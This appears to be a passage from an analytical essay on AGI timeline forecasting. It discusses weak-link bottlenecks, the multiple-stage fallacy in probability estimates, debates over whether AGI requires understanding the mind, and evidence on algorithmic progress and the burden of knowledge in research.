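| θ | Type of average | Average of 1 and 4 | Average of 1 and a number that grows without limit |
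|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic (the ordinary average) | 2.5 | Grows without limit |
| 0 (as a limiting case) | Geometric | 2 | Grows without limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.6 | Approaches 2 |
| Minus infinity (as a limiting case) | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

As θ falls, the smaller number counts for more. At minus infinity, the result depends only on the weakest link, meaning the least developed necessary part, however good the other parts are. The harmonic mean is less extreme, since improving the stronger parts still helps a little.

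The harmonic mean suits weak links because it is the right average for speeds when the times for each part add up. If a machine instantly and perfectly does five months' worth of a ten-month project, the other five months remain, so the project goes only twice as fast. Jones makes the same point in a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), where perfect performance on half the tasks of cancer research only doubles the output. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed of a whole system from the speeds of its parts.

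If AI does 90% of the work in a ten-month project perfectly and in almost no time, one month of work remains and the project goes ten times as fast. If it does 99%, the project goes a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so a forecaster who sees AI master half of the research involved in building AGI should not expect the other half to go much faster as a result.

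These factors assume that people keep putting the same effort into each task. Jones also calculates the gains if a laboratory moves its money to wherever it is most useful, and they are much larger. In one case, θ is −1, machines start with a third of the budget, and AI then becomes infinitely good at 90% of the tasks that people used to do. Research becomes as much as 225 times faster. The tasks still left to people had taken a fifteenth of the budget, so removing the delay from everything else gives a factor of 15, and spending the whole budget on those few tasks gives another 15. If AI takes over only a quarter of the human tasks, research speeds up by at most a factor of four. A bottleneck is therefore much less serious if more spending can relieve it, which is easier for a shortage of chips than for an experiment that takes ten years.

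Weak links can also exist at two levels. Jones points out that faster research in a few areas might do little for the whole economy, because the slow areas would again hold back the average. The same could apply to AGI. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in half of the fields that AGI needs and doesn't speed up the others. The harmonic mean of 2 and 1 is 1.33, so the overall work goes only a third faster.

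### Evidence for the harmonic mean

The best evidence that research works this way comes from teams of people. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) compared the citation impact of scientific papers and patents with the citation records of the people who produced them. A team's less-cited members predicted its impact better than its highly cited ones did, and the average that best predicted impact was typically close to the harmonic mean. If two co-authors have scores of 1 and 9, their joint work should resemble that of people who score 1.8, rather than 5, the ordinary average. The method also predicted the impact of papers and patents outside the data used to develop it. According to Jones, θ was estimated separately for hundreds of fields and appeared to be below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1.

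Applying this to AGI research requires a fairly long inference. The study measured how people combine within a team, while a forecast for AGI depends on how tasks, or whole fields, combine. Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people and not the machines, but thinks the same principles apply. They may, particularly if teams depend on their weaker members because nobody can master every specialism (Jones calls this the burden of knowledge). But the pattern could have other causes. For instance, highly cited researchers might put less effort into papers with junior colleagues, in which case the pattern would not be evidence of how fields such as neuroscience and chip design combine.

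Jones also offers some informal evidence. Statistical software does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics doesn't seem to have advanced nearly as fast. Computers now do about 10<sup>17</sup> times as many calculations per dollar as they did fifty years ago, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. These comparisons make it hard to believe in an arithmetic mean, but they can't show whether θ is −1, −0.5 or −3. Jones also admits that nobody has a good measure of progress in economics.

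The right value for AGI research could differ from the median field's. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because those fields consist almost entirely of thinking, and to help less in fields that depend on experiments. AI research combines both, since much of it is software work but its experiments need many expensive chips. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also argues that computing power and better algorithms mostly trade off, so a developer with mediocre algorithms can partly compensate with more chips. If he is right, treating algorithms and chips as separate weak links makes AGI look further away than it is.

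### Ten conditions multiplied together

Forecasters often ask about a fixed date instead of an average wait. In the example with five separate results, each has a 63% chance of arriving within 20 years. If researchers work in parallel, the chance that all five arrive in that time is 63% to the fifth power, or about 10%. The chance that at least one arrives is over 99%.

The best-known use of this method for AGI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at roughly human cost or less. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability that each would be met by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

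| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker | 16% |
| Companies can build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
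| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1% and the last five to 38%, for a product of 0.4%. No single condition explains why the result is so small. Even if the least likely condition, on running costs, were certain to be met, the result would be only 2.5%. Removing the robot condition, as a purely cognitive definition of AGI would, also makes little difference.

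### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers replied that the forecast was an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, popularised the term using a prediction by the forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was about 75%.

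Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial probability may have been reasonable. He criticises three mistakes that people tend to make when they multiply probabilities: they treat related conditions as independent, forget other routes to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 100%. All three usually make the answer too low, and a sceptic can lower it further by adding stages. Yudkowsky calls the method "doomed" in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea.

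Treating related events as independent has done serious harm outside forecasting. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes how a paediatrician squared the chance of one cot death in the Clark family, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two. But cot deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings, so a second death is more likely after a first.

The five-result example, in the version where half the chance is shared, gives an idea of how much this could matter for AGI. Each result still has a 63% chance of arriving within 20 years, but the chance that all five do rises from 10% to 40%, and the median wait for all five falls from 41 years to 27. A forecaster can still get the right answer by multiplying, but has to use 63% for the first result, then 77%, 88%, 95% and 98% for the others, because each success makes it more likely that the common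 breakthrough has happened.

Yudkowsky thinks people rarely raise their estimates that far for successes they have only imagined. Someone who accepted the principle but raised their estimates only from 63% to 70%, 75%, 80% and 80% would get a combined probability of 21%, about half the correct figure.

### Conditions that aren't really necessary

Christiano thinks the AGI forecast has a different problem, which better conditional probabilities would not solve. In his view, many of the ten conditions can make up for one another. If five random numbers are each equally likely to be above or below their average, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is one half, because a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, unusually good algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and a sufficiently capable AI could manage with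 the robots that already exist.

The same applies to the derailments. A war that delayed AGI by five years would stop it from arriving by 2043 only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in the five years before that. Christiano therefore wanted to add up the delays and accelerations, then see whether AGI still arrived by 2043.

Another commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* pointed out that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had included surprises that slow AI down but none that speed it up. The commenter suggested an international race to build AGI, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, the probability of AGI by 2043 rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. The commenter admitted that it would be hard for these events to put AGI back on schedule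 if, as the original figures imply, it was likely to miss the date by decades. Sanders replied that including them was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

### The case for multiplying

The rule itself is sound, because if each probability correctly takes the earlier conditions into account, their product equals the chance that all of them come true. Sanders knew about the alleged fallacy and said that the estimates already allowed for the links between conditions. For example, the 46% for chips and electricity would have been much lower without the assumption that AI was succeeding. Sanders also asked critics to supply their own figures, which is fair, since anyone can say that a list of conditions is too long.

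Yudkowsky's other main example was a model by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that its probabilities were conditional and that one route did seem much more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he added that two examples were too few to show that multiplying probabilities tends to mislead. Businesses routinely use this method to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and Kaufman thinks it works much better for them than guessing the total directly would. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

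Those successes are encouraging, but the people behind them could usually check their estimates against results. A company, for example, sees thousands of customers go through each step. The method is most reliable when forecasters have data like this for each step, and AGI forecasters have very little because nobody has watched an AGI project go from start to finish.

Their answers are also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the true chance of failing each condition was half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated. The 60% for algorithms would become 80%, for example, and the 16% for running costs would become 58%. None of the new figures seems extreme, but the total rises from 0.4% to 12%. Adding the three possible accelerations at 5% each raises it to about 24%. That is sixty times the original estimate but still well below one half, so a forecaster who accepted all these corrections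 would still put the median date for this demanding kind of AGI after 2043.

People who expect AGI soon can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of alternative routes can inflate a probability, just as a long list of requirements can shrink it. If ten routes to AGI are independent and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If all ten would succeed or fail with the same advance in computing, the chance is 10%.

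## Whether the mind must be understood before it can be built

The need for broad knowledge delays AGI only if its builders must wait for progress in at least one of the fields involved. The strongest argument that they must wait concerns the science of the mind. If nobody can write software for a general intelligence without first knowing how human intelligence works, AGI can't arrive until neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have worked that out, which is a very large job.

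### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made this argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 essay for MIT Technology Review. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would far surpass human intelligence. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post about the dispute, reprints long passages from both sides.

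Allen and Greaves started from the premise that AGI needs better software as well as faster hardware. Kurzweil's date relied on computing power continuing to get cheaper, but running existing software faster wouldn't make it smarter. Allen and Greaves also held that building smarter software first requires a scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition, and they thought scientists were only "scraping the surface" of this.

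The last premise was that such understanding gets harder to extend, because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". In further extracts on the website *Existential risk from AI*, they add that big discoveries in neuroscience come irregularly, between long stretches of slow laboratory work. Smooth exponential progress in computer chips therefore gives no reason to expect the same in brain science.

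Allen and Greaves also considered ways to build a mind without first understanding it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, which sets out their argument premise by premise, lists two: duplicating a brain, and creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought a brain scan would be useless without knowing how the brain's parts behave, just as a diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated that comparison. As for starting from scratch, they saw no exponential improvement in AI research and expected the complexity brake to slow that research too.

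If all this is right, AGI will be late, but the argument doesn't establish how late. AI Impacts criticizes it on these grounds, since knowing that progress is slow and that there is far to go isn't enough to determine whether AGI will arrive by 2045. The 2006 poll at the AI@50 conference provides a rough figure. Slightly under half of respondents expected people to understand the brain's basic operations well enough within fifty years. Someone who accepted that opinion and believed AGI required this understanding would put their median date for AGI in the late 2050s at the earliest, since engineers would still have to write the software.

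### Two replies from 2011

Kurzweil replied within a week or so in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He argued that individual projects succeed or fail unpredictably but overall measures such as computing power per dollar follow a steady path, much as a gas is highly predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. When one technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers look harder for a replacement.

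The comparison to a gas works better for chips than for theories of the mind. A gas is predictable because it has so many molecules that no single one matters much. If AGI depended on two or three great discoveries, their timing could be as unpredictable as the path of a single molecule.

Kurzweil's more interesting reply was that the brain's design is simpler than its number of connections suggests. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but he estimated that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. A full list of the connections would be over a million times longer than that, so the genome can't specify them one by one. The brain must therefore contain a great deal of repetition, and any knowledge the genome doesn't supply must come from experience, which an AI system can also have.

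This limits the length of the design, but a short design can still take a long time to find, just as a ten-character password can take centuries to guess. Kurzweil did show that the essential design might be a compact learning system, which makes it seem less likely that builders would have to reproduce Allen and Greaves's endless layers of complexity. His passing remark that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things has turned out to matter more than the rest of his reply.

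Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, disputed the second premise in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. If scanners keep improving, and if thinking depends on the pattern of a brain and not on its material, a detailed enough copy would think even if no one could explain how.

Allen and Greaves had anticipated this by arguing that a scan must capture how the brain works over time as well as its structure. Cannon replied that they had given no reason why scanners couldn't do that too. This disagreement is unresolved because nobody has copied a human brain. But there are other ways to get a working system without a theory of it.

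### How training replaces a theory

A language model learns by predicting text. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She put the ice in the freezer so it wouldn't melt", and the network is predicting the last word. Before training, it gives every word in its vocabulary a tiny probability. The training program then calculates a penalty called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to "melt". The loss is 1.61 if that probability is 20% and 0.69 if it is 50%.

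For each of the network's adjustable values, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then nudges the value in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this on more text a huge number of times. Predicting "melt" reliably is hard without somehow representing what freezers do to ice, so the network ends up with some such representation. No one wrote this representation or needed to know what form it would take.

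People do have to choose the objective (here, a low loss), the general layout of the network, the data and the amount of computing power. To make these choices, they need to know about learning, but they don't need to understand the thinking that results. Evolution is a more extreme case, since it produced human brains without understanding anything.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that developers use a variety of techniques. But he thinks these mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler and "less interpretable" process, the training of a predictor on a very large body of data. Allen and Greaves assumed that someone would have to design the intelligent part. If Pachocki is right, most of what looks like design puts an already trained ability to use.

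Researchers still can't fully explain the networks they have trained. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted from seeking full understanding towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey gives practical reasons, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

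Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in even very large models are now understandable, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. One of his main examples is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to the people who first studied it. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were understandable.

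Even if Cammarata is right, the understanding came years after the network worked. This is strong evidence against the general claim that people must understand an intelligent system before they can build it. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the systems that researchers have built without understanding them may lack the abilities that are hardest to get this way. A lack of understanding could also delay the use of AGI without delaying its invention, if governments or companies refused to deploy systems nobody could explain. Lindsey warns that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch.

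### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that putting human understanding into AI systems has usually been a mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed seventy years of research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power work best in the end, by a large margin.

Most computer-chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers likewise abandoned hand-designed edge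 detectors for networks that learn which visual features to detect.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building knowledge into their systems because doing so is satisfying and always helps in the short term. Later, the built-in knowledge stops helping and can get in the way, because it complicates the system and makes it less able to use additional computing power as it becomes available. He considers the contents of minds endlessly complex, so he argues that developers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover them for itself.

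All four examples are tasks with a clear score and either plentiful data or an easy way to generate it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, had only about 170,000 known structures to learn from, and its designers improved it a lot by building in knowledge of evolution and geometry. Human knowledge probably helps most where examples are scarce. Sutton's history therefore supports a forecast of early AGI only to the extent that developers can find or generate enough training data for the remaining abilities.

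### What deep learning borrowed

Several of the general methods came from outside computer science. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the first artificial neuron in 1943. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early learning network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Another psychologist, David Rumelhart, worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams on the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, which calculates how each adjustable value affects the loss. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on animal conditioning.

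Convolution, one of the few built-in ideas that Sutton says modern vision networks kept, came partly from neuroscience. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version, published in 1980, on recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made from the visual cortex of cats around 1960.

The loss described above came from statistics, where it is a standard way of fitting a model to data. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the mathematics behind making many small, noisy corrections. Graphics processors came from chip engineers, who had designed them for video games. In 2012 Hinton and two students used two consumer graphics cards to train AlexNet, the convolutional network whose victory in an image-recognition contest persuaded much of the field to switch to deep learning.

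Deep learning did draw on other fields, but for a forecast the timing of these contributions matters more than their number. About fifty years passed between the recordings from cats and AlexNet, and if brain science was needed at all, it was needed early in that period. Researchers had working convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, and for the next two decades they mainly lacked data and computing power rather than further discoveries about the visual cortex.

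Neuroscience may have saved time without being indispensable. An engineer could arrive at convolution by noticing that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the other side of the picture. Since 2020, vision networks with very little convolution have also matched convolutional ones when given enough data, as Sutton would have predicted.

### How many ideas recent progress took

If AGI were the sum of many discoveries from many fields, we might expect recent progress to consist of many contributions of similar size. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 36 innovations in the pretraining of two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The count does not show whether these contributions were similar in size, because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new kind of network.

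In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much individual ideas contributed to progress. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of language performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern network and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most cut the requirement by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from an older type of network, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

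Most of the missing progress seems to come from ideas that become more valuable as computing power grows. One such idea is the transformer, the successor to an older network called the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. In the experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023.

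| Source of the gain by 2023 | Reduction in computing power needed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other ideas included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. Two ideas, the transformer and the better balance, account for 88% of the total, and neither required a new theory of the mind. The transformer came from researchers at Google working on machine translation, although its central operation, attention, has that older link to research on human vision. The better balance came from training many networks of different sizes and measuring which did best.

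These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values, while leading models by 2023 had more than a hundred billion. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, many small ideas they didn't test, or errors in the extrapolation. Sanderson and colleagues agree in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that the transformer's advantage depends on computing power, but they give more credit to improvements that work at any scale.

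Data seems to have mattered more in recent years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their comparison starts after the invention of the transformer, so it leaves out the largest idea in the table. They also point out that many design improvements keep very large training runs from breaking down rather than saving computing power, and small experiments can't measure that benefit. Still, the data improvements came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, which required skilled engineering but not a science of cognition.

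Computing power grew about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly two thirds of the combined gain from computing power and algorithms if algorithms contributed a factor of 3,360, and about three fifths if they contributed a factor of 22,000.

None of these studies includes the methods that turn a trained predictor into a system that reasons. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has roots in psychology, and here it produced a jump that better prediction alone had not. But computer scientists had been developing it for decades, so the jump did not require any new discovery in psychology.

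This history partly supports Allen and Greaves. They expected irregular flashes of insight, and Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress came mostly from rare changes of architecture, separated by long periods of small refinements. The steady overall trend that Kurzweil trusted may result more from steady spending on computers than from a steady flow of ideas. If the next step requires another idea as important as the transformer, nobody can tell from past trends when someone will have it.

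The complexity brake has less support, at least for AI. It predicts that progress will slow as the subject gets deeper. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is the opposite of what the brake predicts, though it is one company's result on one kind of data, and the curve alone doesn't separate new ideas from extra computing power.

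### What may still be missing

Few people now argue that scientists must understand the mind before machines can do anything intelligent. Sceptics tend instead to name particular abilities that they think current methods won't supply. Three quarters of respondents to the AAAI's poll also doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough for AGI.

One such ability is continual learning. An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a language model's adjustable values normally stay fixed after training. Sutton himself raised this objection in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks language models rely too heavily on imitating human text, which is a way of building in human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The bitter lesson therefore supports learning and computing power, but not necessarily language models.

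Current systems partly get around the problem. They can save notes, search through them later and read very long documents before answering, and developers regularly release retrained versions. These methods work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills that are hard to write down. Retraining a network on each new experience can overwrite older abilities, a problem psychologists described in the late 1980s.

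Neuroscience offers a possible remedy. In a well-known theory from 1995, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so keeps its older knowledge. DeepMind used a similar kind of replay in its 2015 Atari-playing program and called it biologically inspired. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already published the technique in 1992 as a way to make reinforcement learning more efficient. Even if replay solved the problem, it would be hard to say whether AI had needed neuroscience to find it.

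Data efficiency is probably the best argument for brain-inspired AI. Patel and Han refer to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining data. Someone who hears and reads ten million words a year has encountered 200 million words by the age of twenty, about a millionth of the number of tokens. People also learn from sight and touch, and evolution gives them a head start, but if Kurzweil's figure for the genome is right, that head start can't contain much detailed knowledge. A better way of learning evidently exists. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, said in November 2025 that current models generalise far worse than people and that the field had returned to an age of research.

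Inefficient learning delays AGI only if developers run out of data or money first. They can generate synthetic data and let models practise on problems with answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think the supply will run out, although they didn't test whether synthetic data can replace real data. Inefficient learning looks like a much more serious problem for work with few examples and no quick way to check the result, such as running a company for ten years.

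Heavy energy use, which *NeuroAI and Beyond* also lists as a weakness, is less of an obstacle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so far more efficient hardware is clearly possible. High energy use makes AGI expensive but doesn't prevent it, so it could delay AGI only under definitions that limit cost.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks the missing part is a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues this idea. In his view, text contains too little information about the physical world for a language model to learn a world model properly.

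Language models seem to have acquired some of what LeCun describes, at least for computers, since a system that writes and repairs a large program has to anticipate what its changes will do. They understand physical situations less reliably. LeCun's remedy is another neural network, which would learn mainly from video and predict abstract features of a scene instead of every detail. If he is right, AGI needs a new training objective, and builders could find one without explaining how people think. His scepticism about language models therefore gives little support to Allen and Greaves.

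The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues raise a more radical objection. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) offers a proof that creating human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. They imagine a developer who receives examples of human behaviour and has to find a program that behaves similarly. The program only has to do modestly better than chance. They show that a method for finding it in a reasonable time would also solve problems that computer scientists believe can't be solved in a reasonable time.

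The proof is hard to apply to real people because it concerns a method that would have to work for every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns with no regularities to exploit. Human behaviour is only one pattern, and it is full of regularities. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that training a network of only three neurons is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable values. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that success on a limited set of tests doesn't prove human-level cognition, but their theorem doesn't give forecasters a reason to change their forecasts.

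### An ability that stays flat

The two views lead to different predictions about abilities that AI systems lack. If training can replace theory, a missing ability should improve as developers add computing power, data and practice. If AGI must wait for another science, at least one necessary ability should stay flat while everything else improves, then rise once someone applies an idea from that science.

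Long-term memory may be an ability that must be understood before it can be built. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models against their definition of AGI, the total rose from 27% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 57% for GPT-5, released in 2025, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Allen and Greaves would expect this kind of lack of progress. However, two models are a very small sample, and developers had built both with fixed parameters, so neither had much chance to show improvement.

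How memory improves from here would be more informative than the zero. If larger models with better note-taking start to learn a job as well as a new employee does, memory was an engineering problem. If they don't, and the solution is a training method that machine-learning researchers find by trial and error, AGI needed a new idea but not a broader range of sciences. The case would support the claim that the mind must be understood first only if progress waited for a discovery about, say, the hippocampus, and even then only for memory.

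Such a test has to be large. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea whose value grows with computing power may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. A neuroscientist's proposal could therefore fail in a university laboratory even if it is the part that artificial general intelligence still lacks. Similarly, an ability that doesn't seem to improve as small models grow could start to improve in models that only a few companies can afford to train.

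## What it costs people to combine fields, and whether AI lowers the cost

Even if builders don't need a theory of the mind, they might need one idea from another science, such as how the brain stores new memories. Somebody has to notice that the idea would help and turn it into working software, which takes some knowledge of both fields.

### Longer training, narrower experts and larger teams

The best-known account of the time and effort it takes to acquire such knowledge is *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* by the economist Benjamin Jones (2008), whose work on weak links came up earlier. The paper starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing. A company can sell its machines in a day, but each person has to acquire knowledge by studying, and can only learn so fast. As the stock of knowledge grows, every generation has more to learn before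 it can add anything, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

People can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower area and relying on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which Ted Hoff conceived and developed with Stan Mazor. Neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

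Jones tested whether inventors in general were responding in these ways by analysing 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and looking up the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in a different field | Down about 6% per decade |

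Teams grew in all 36 technological categories that Jones examined. The measure of field changes excludes teams because a team member can seem to have changed fields when a colleague supplied the new expertise.

Jones also compared fields over the same period. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors who built on more knowledge worked in larger teams and switched fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet in 31 of the 36 categories, inventors typically got their first patent at 29, so people in fields that built on more knowledge were not training for longer.

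Jones explains this surprising result with a model in which the basic knowledge behind aircraft, for example, is arranged around a circle, with fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science at different points. A person who learns a share *b* of the circle, where knowledge has depth *D*, has to learn an amount *b* × *D*, and the effort their education takes depends on that amount. People choose between fields partly by expected income, which evens out the rewards, so they are willing to put about the same total effort into education in every field. If one field is twice as deep as another, its inventors therefore learn half as large a share of their circle, and it takes twice as many of them to cover it all.

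If the same is true of AGI, needing deep knowledge from many fields should mainly lead to larger teams of narrower people. The burden of knowledge also grows slowly compared with most AGI timelines. If Jones's trends continued for another 25 years, inventors would get their first patent less than two years later than now, and teams would be about a third larger. These figures don't justify adding decades to a forecast to account for the growth of science, and the current difficulty of combining fields matters more than how quickly it is increasing.

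It is also uncertain how much of the difficulty of modern research comes from the burden of knowledge. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) mentions the burden in a discussion of falling research productivity. Its example is that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But this may be because engineers made the easy improvements first. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay that disputes Jones's explanation, suggests other possible causes, including wasteful scientific institutions and growing barriers between an idea and a finished product.

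### The pivot penalty

An established researcher who changes fields has to take on part of this burden again. Ryan Hill, Jones and colleagues measured the effect in a 2025 *Nature* paper that covered millions of papers and patents. They compared the journals cited in a researcher's new paper with those the researcher had cited before. They call the distance between the two the pivot, which is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if it cites entirely different ones.

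The calculation treats each set of citations as a list of numbers, with one number per journal:

pivot = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* is the list for the earlier work and *v* is the list for the new paper. The product *u* · *v* is found by multiplying the two numbers for each journal and adding the results, and |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squares in *u*. Suppose a neuroscientist has cited a neuroscience journal 80 times and a psychology journal 20 times, then writes a paper that cites the neuroscience journal twice and a machine-learning journal eight times. Only the neuroscience journal is in both lists, so *u* · *v* is 80 × 2 = 160. |*u*| |*v*| is 680, and 160 / 680 is about 0.24, so the pivot is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

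The most-cited 5% of papers in their field and year included 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots, but only 2.2% of those with the largest. In his talk for the San Francisco Fed, Jones showed that the decline with pivot size was steeper in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and steeper again in the 2010s. The results for patents were similar.

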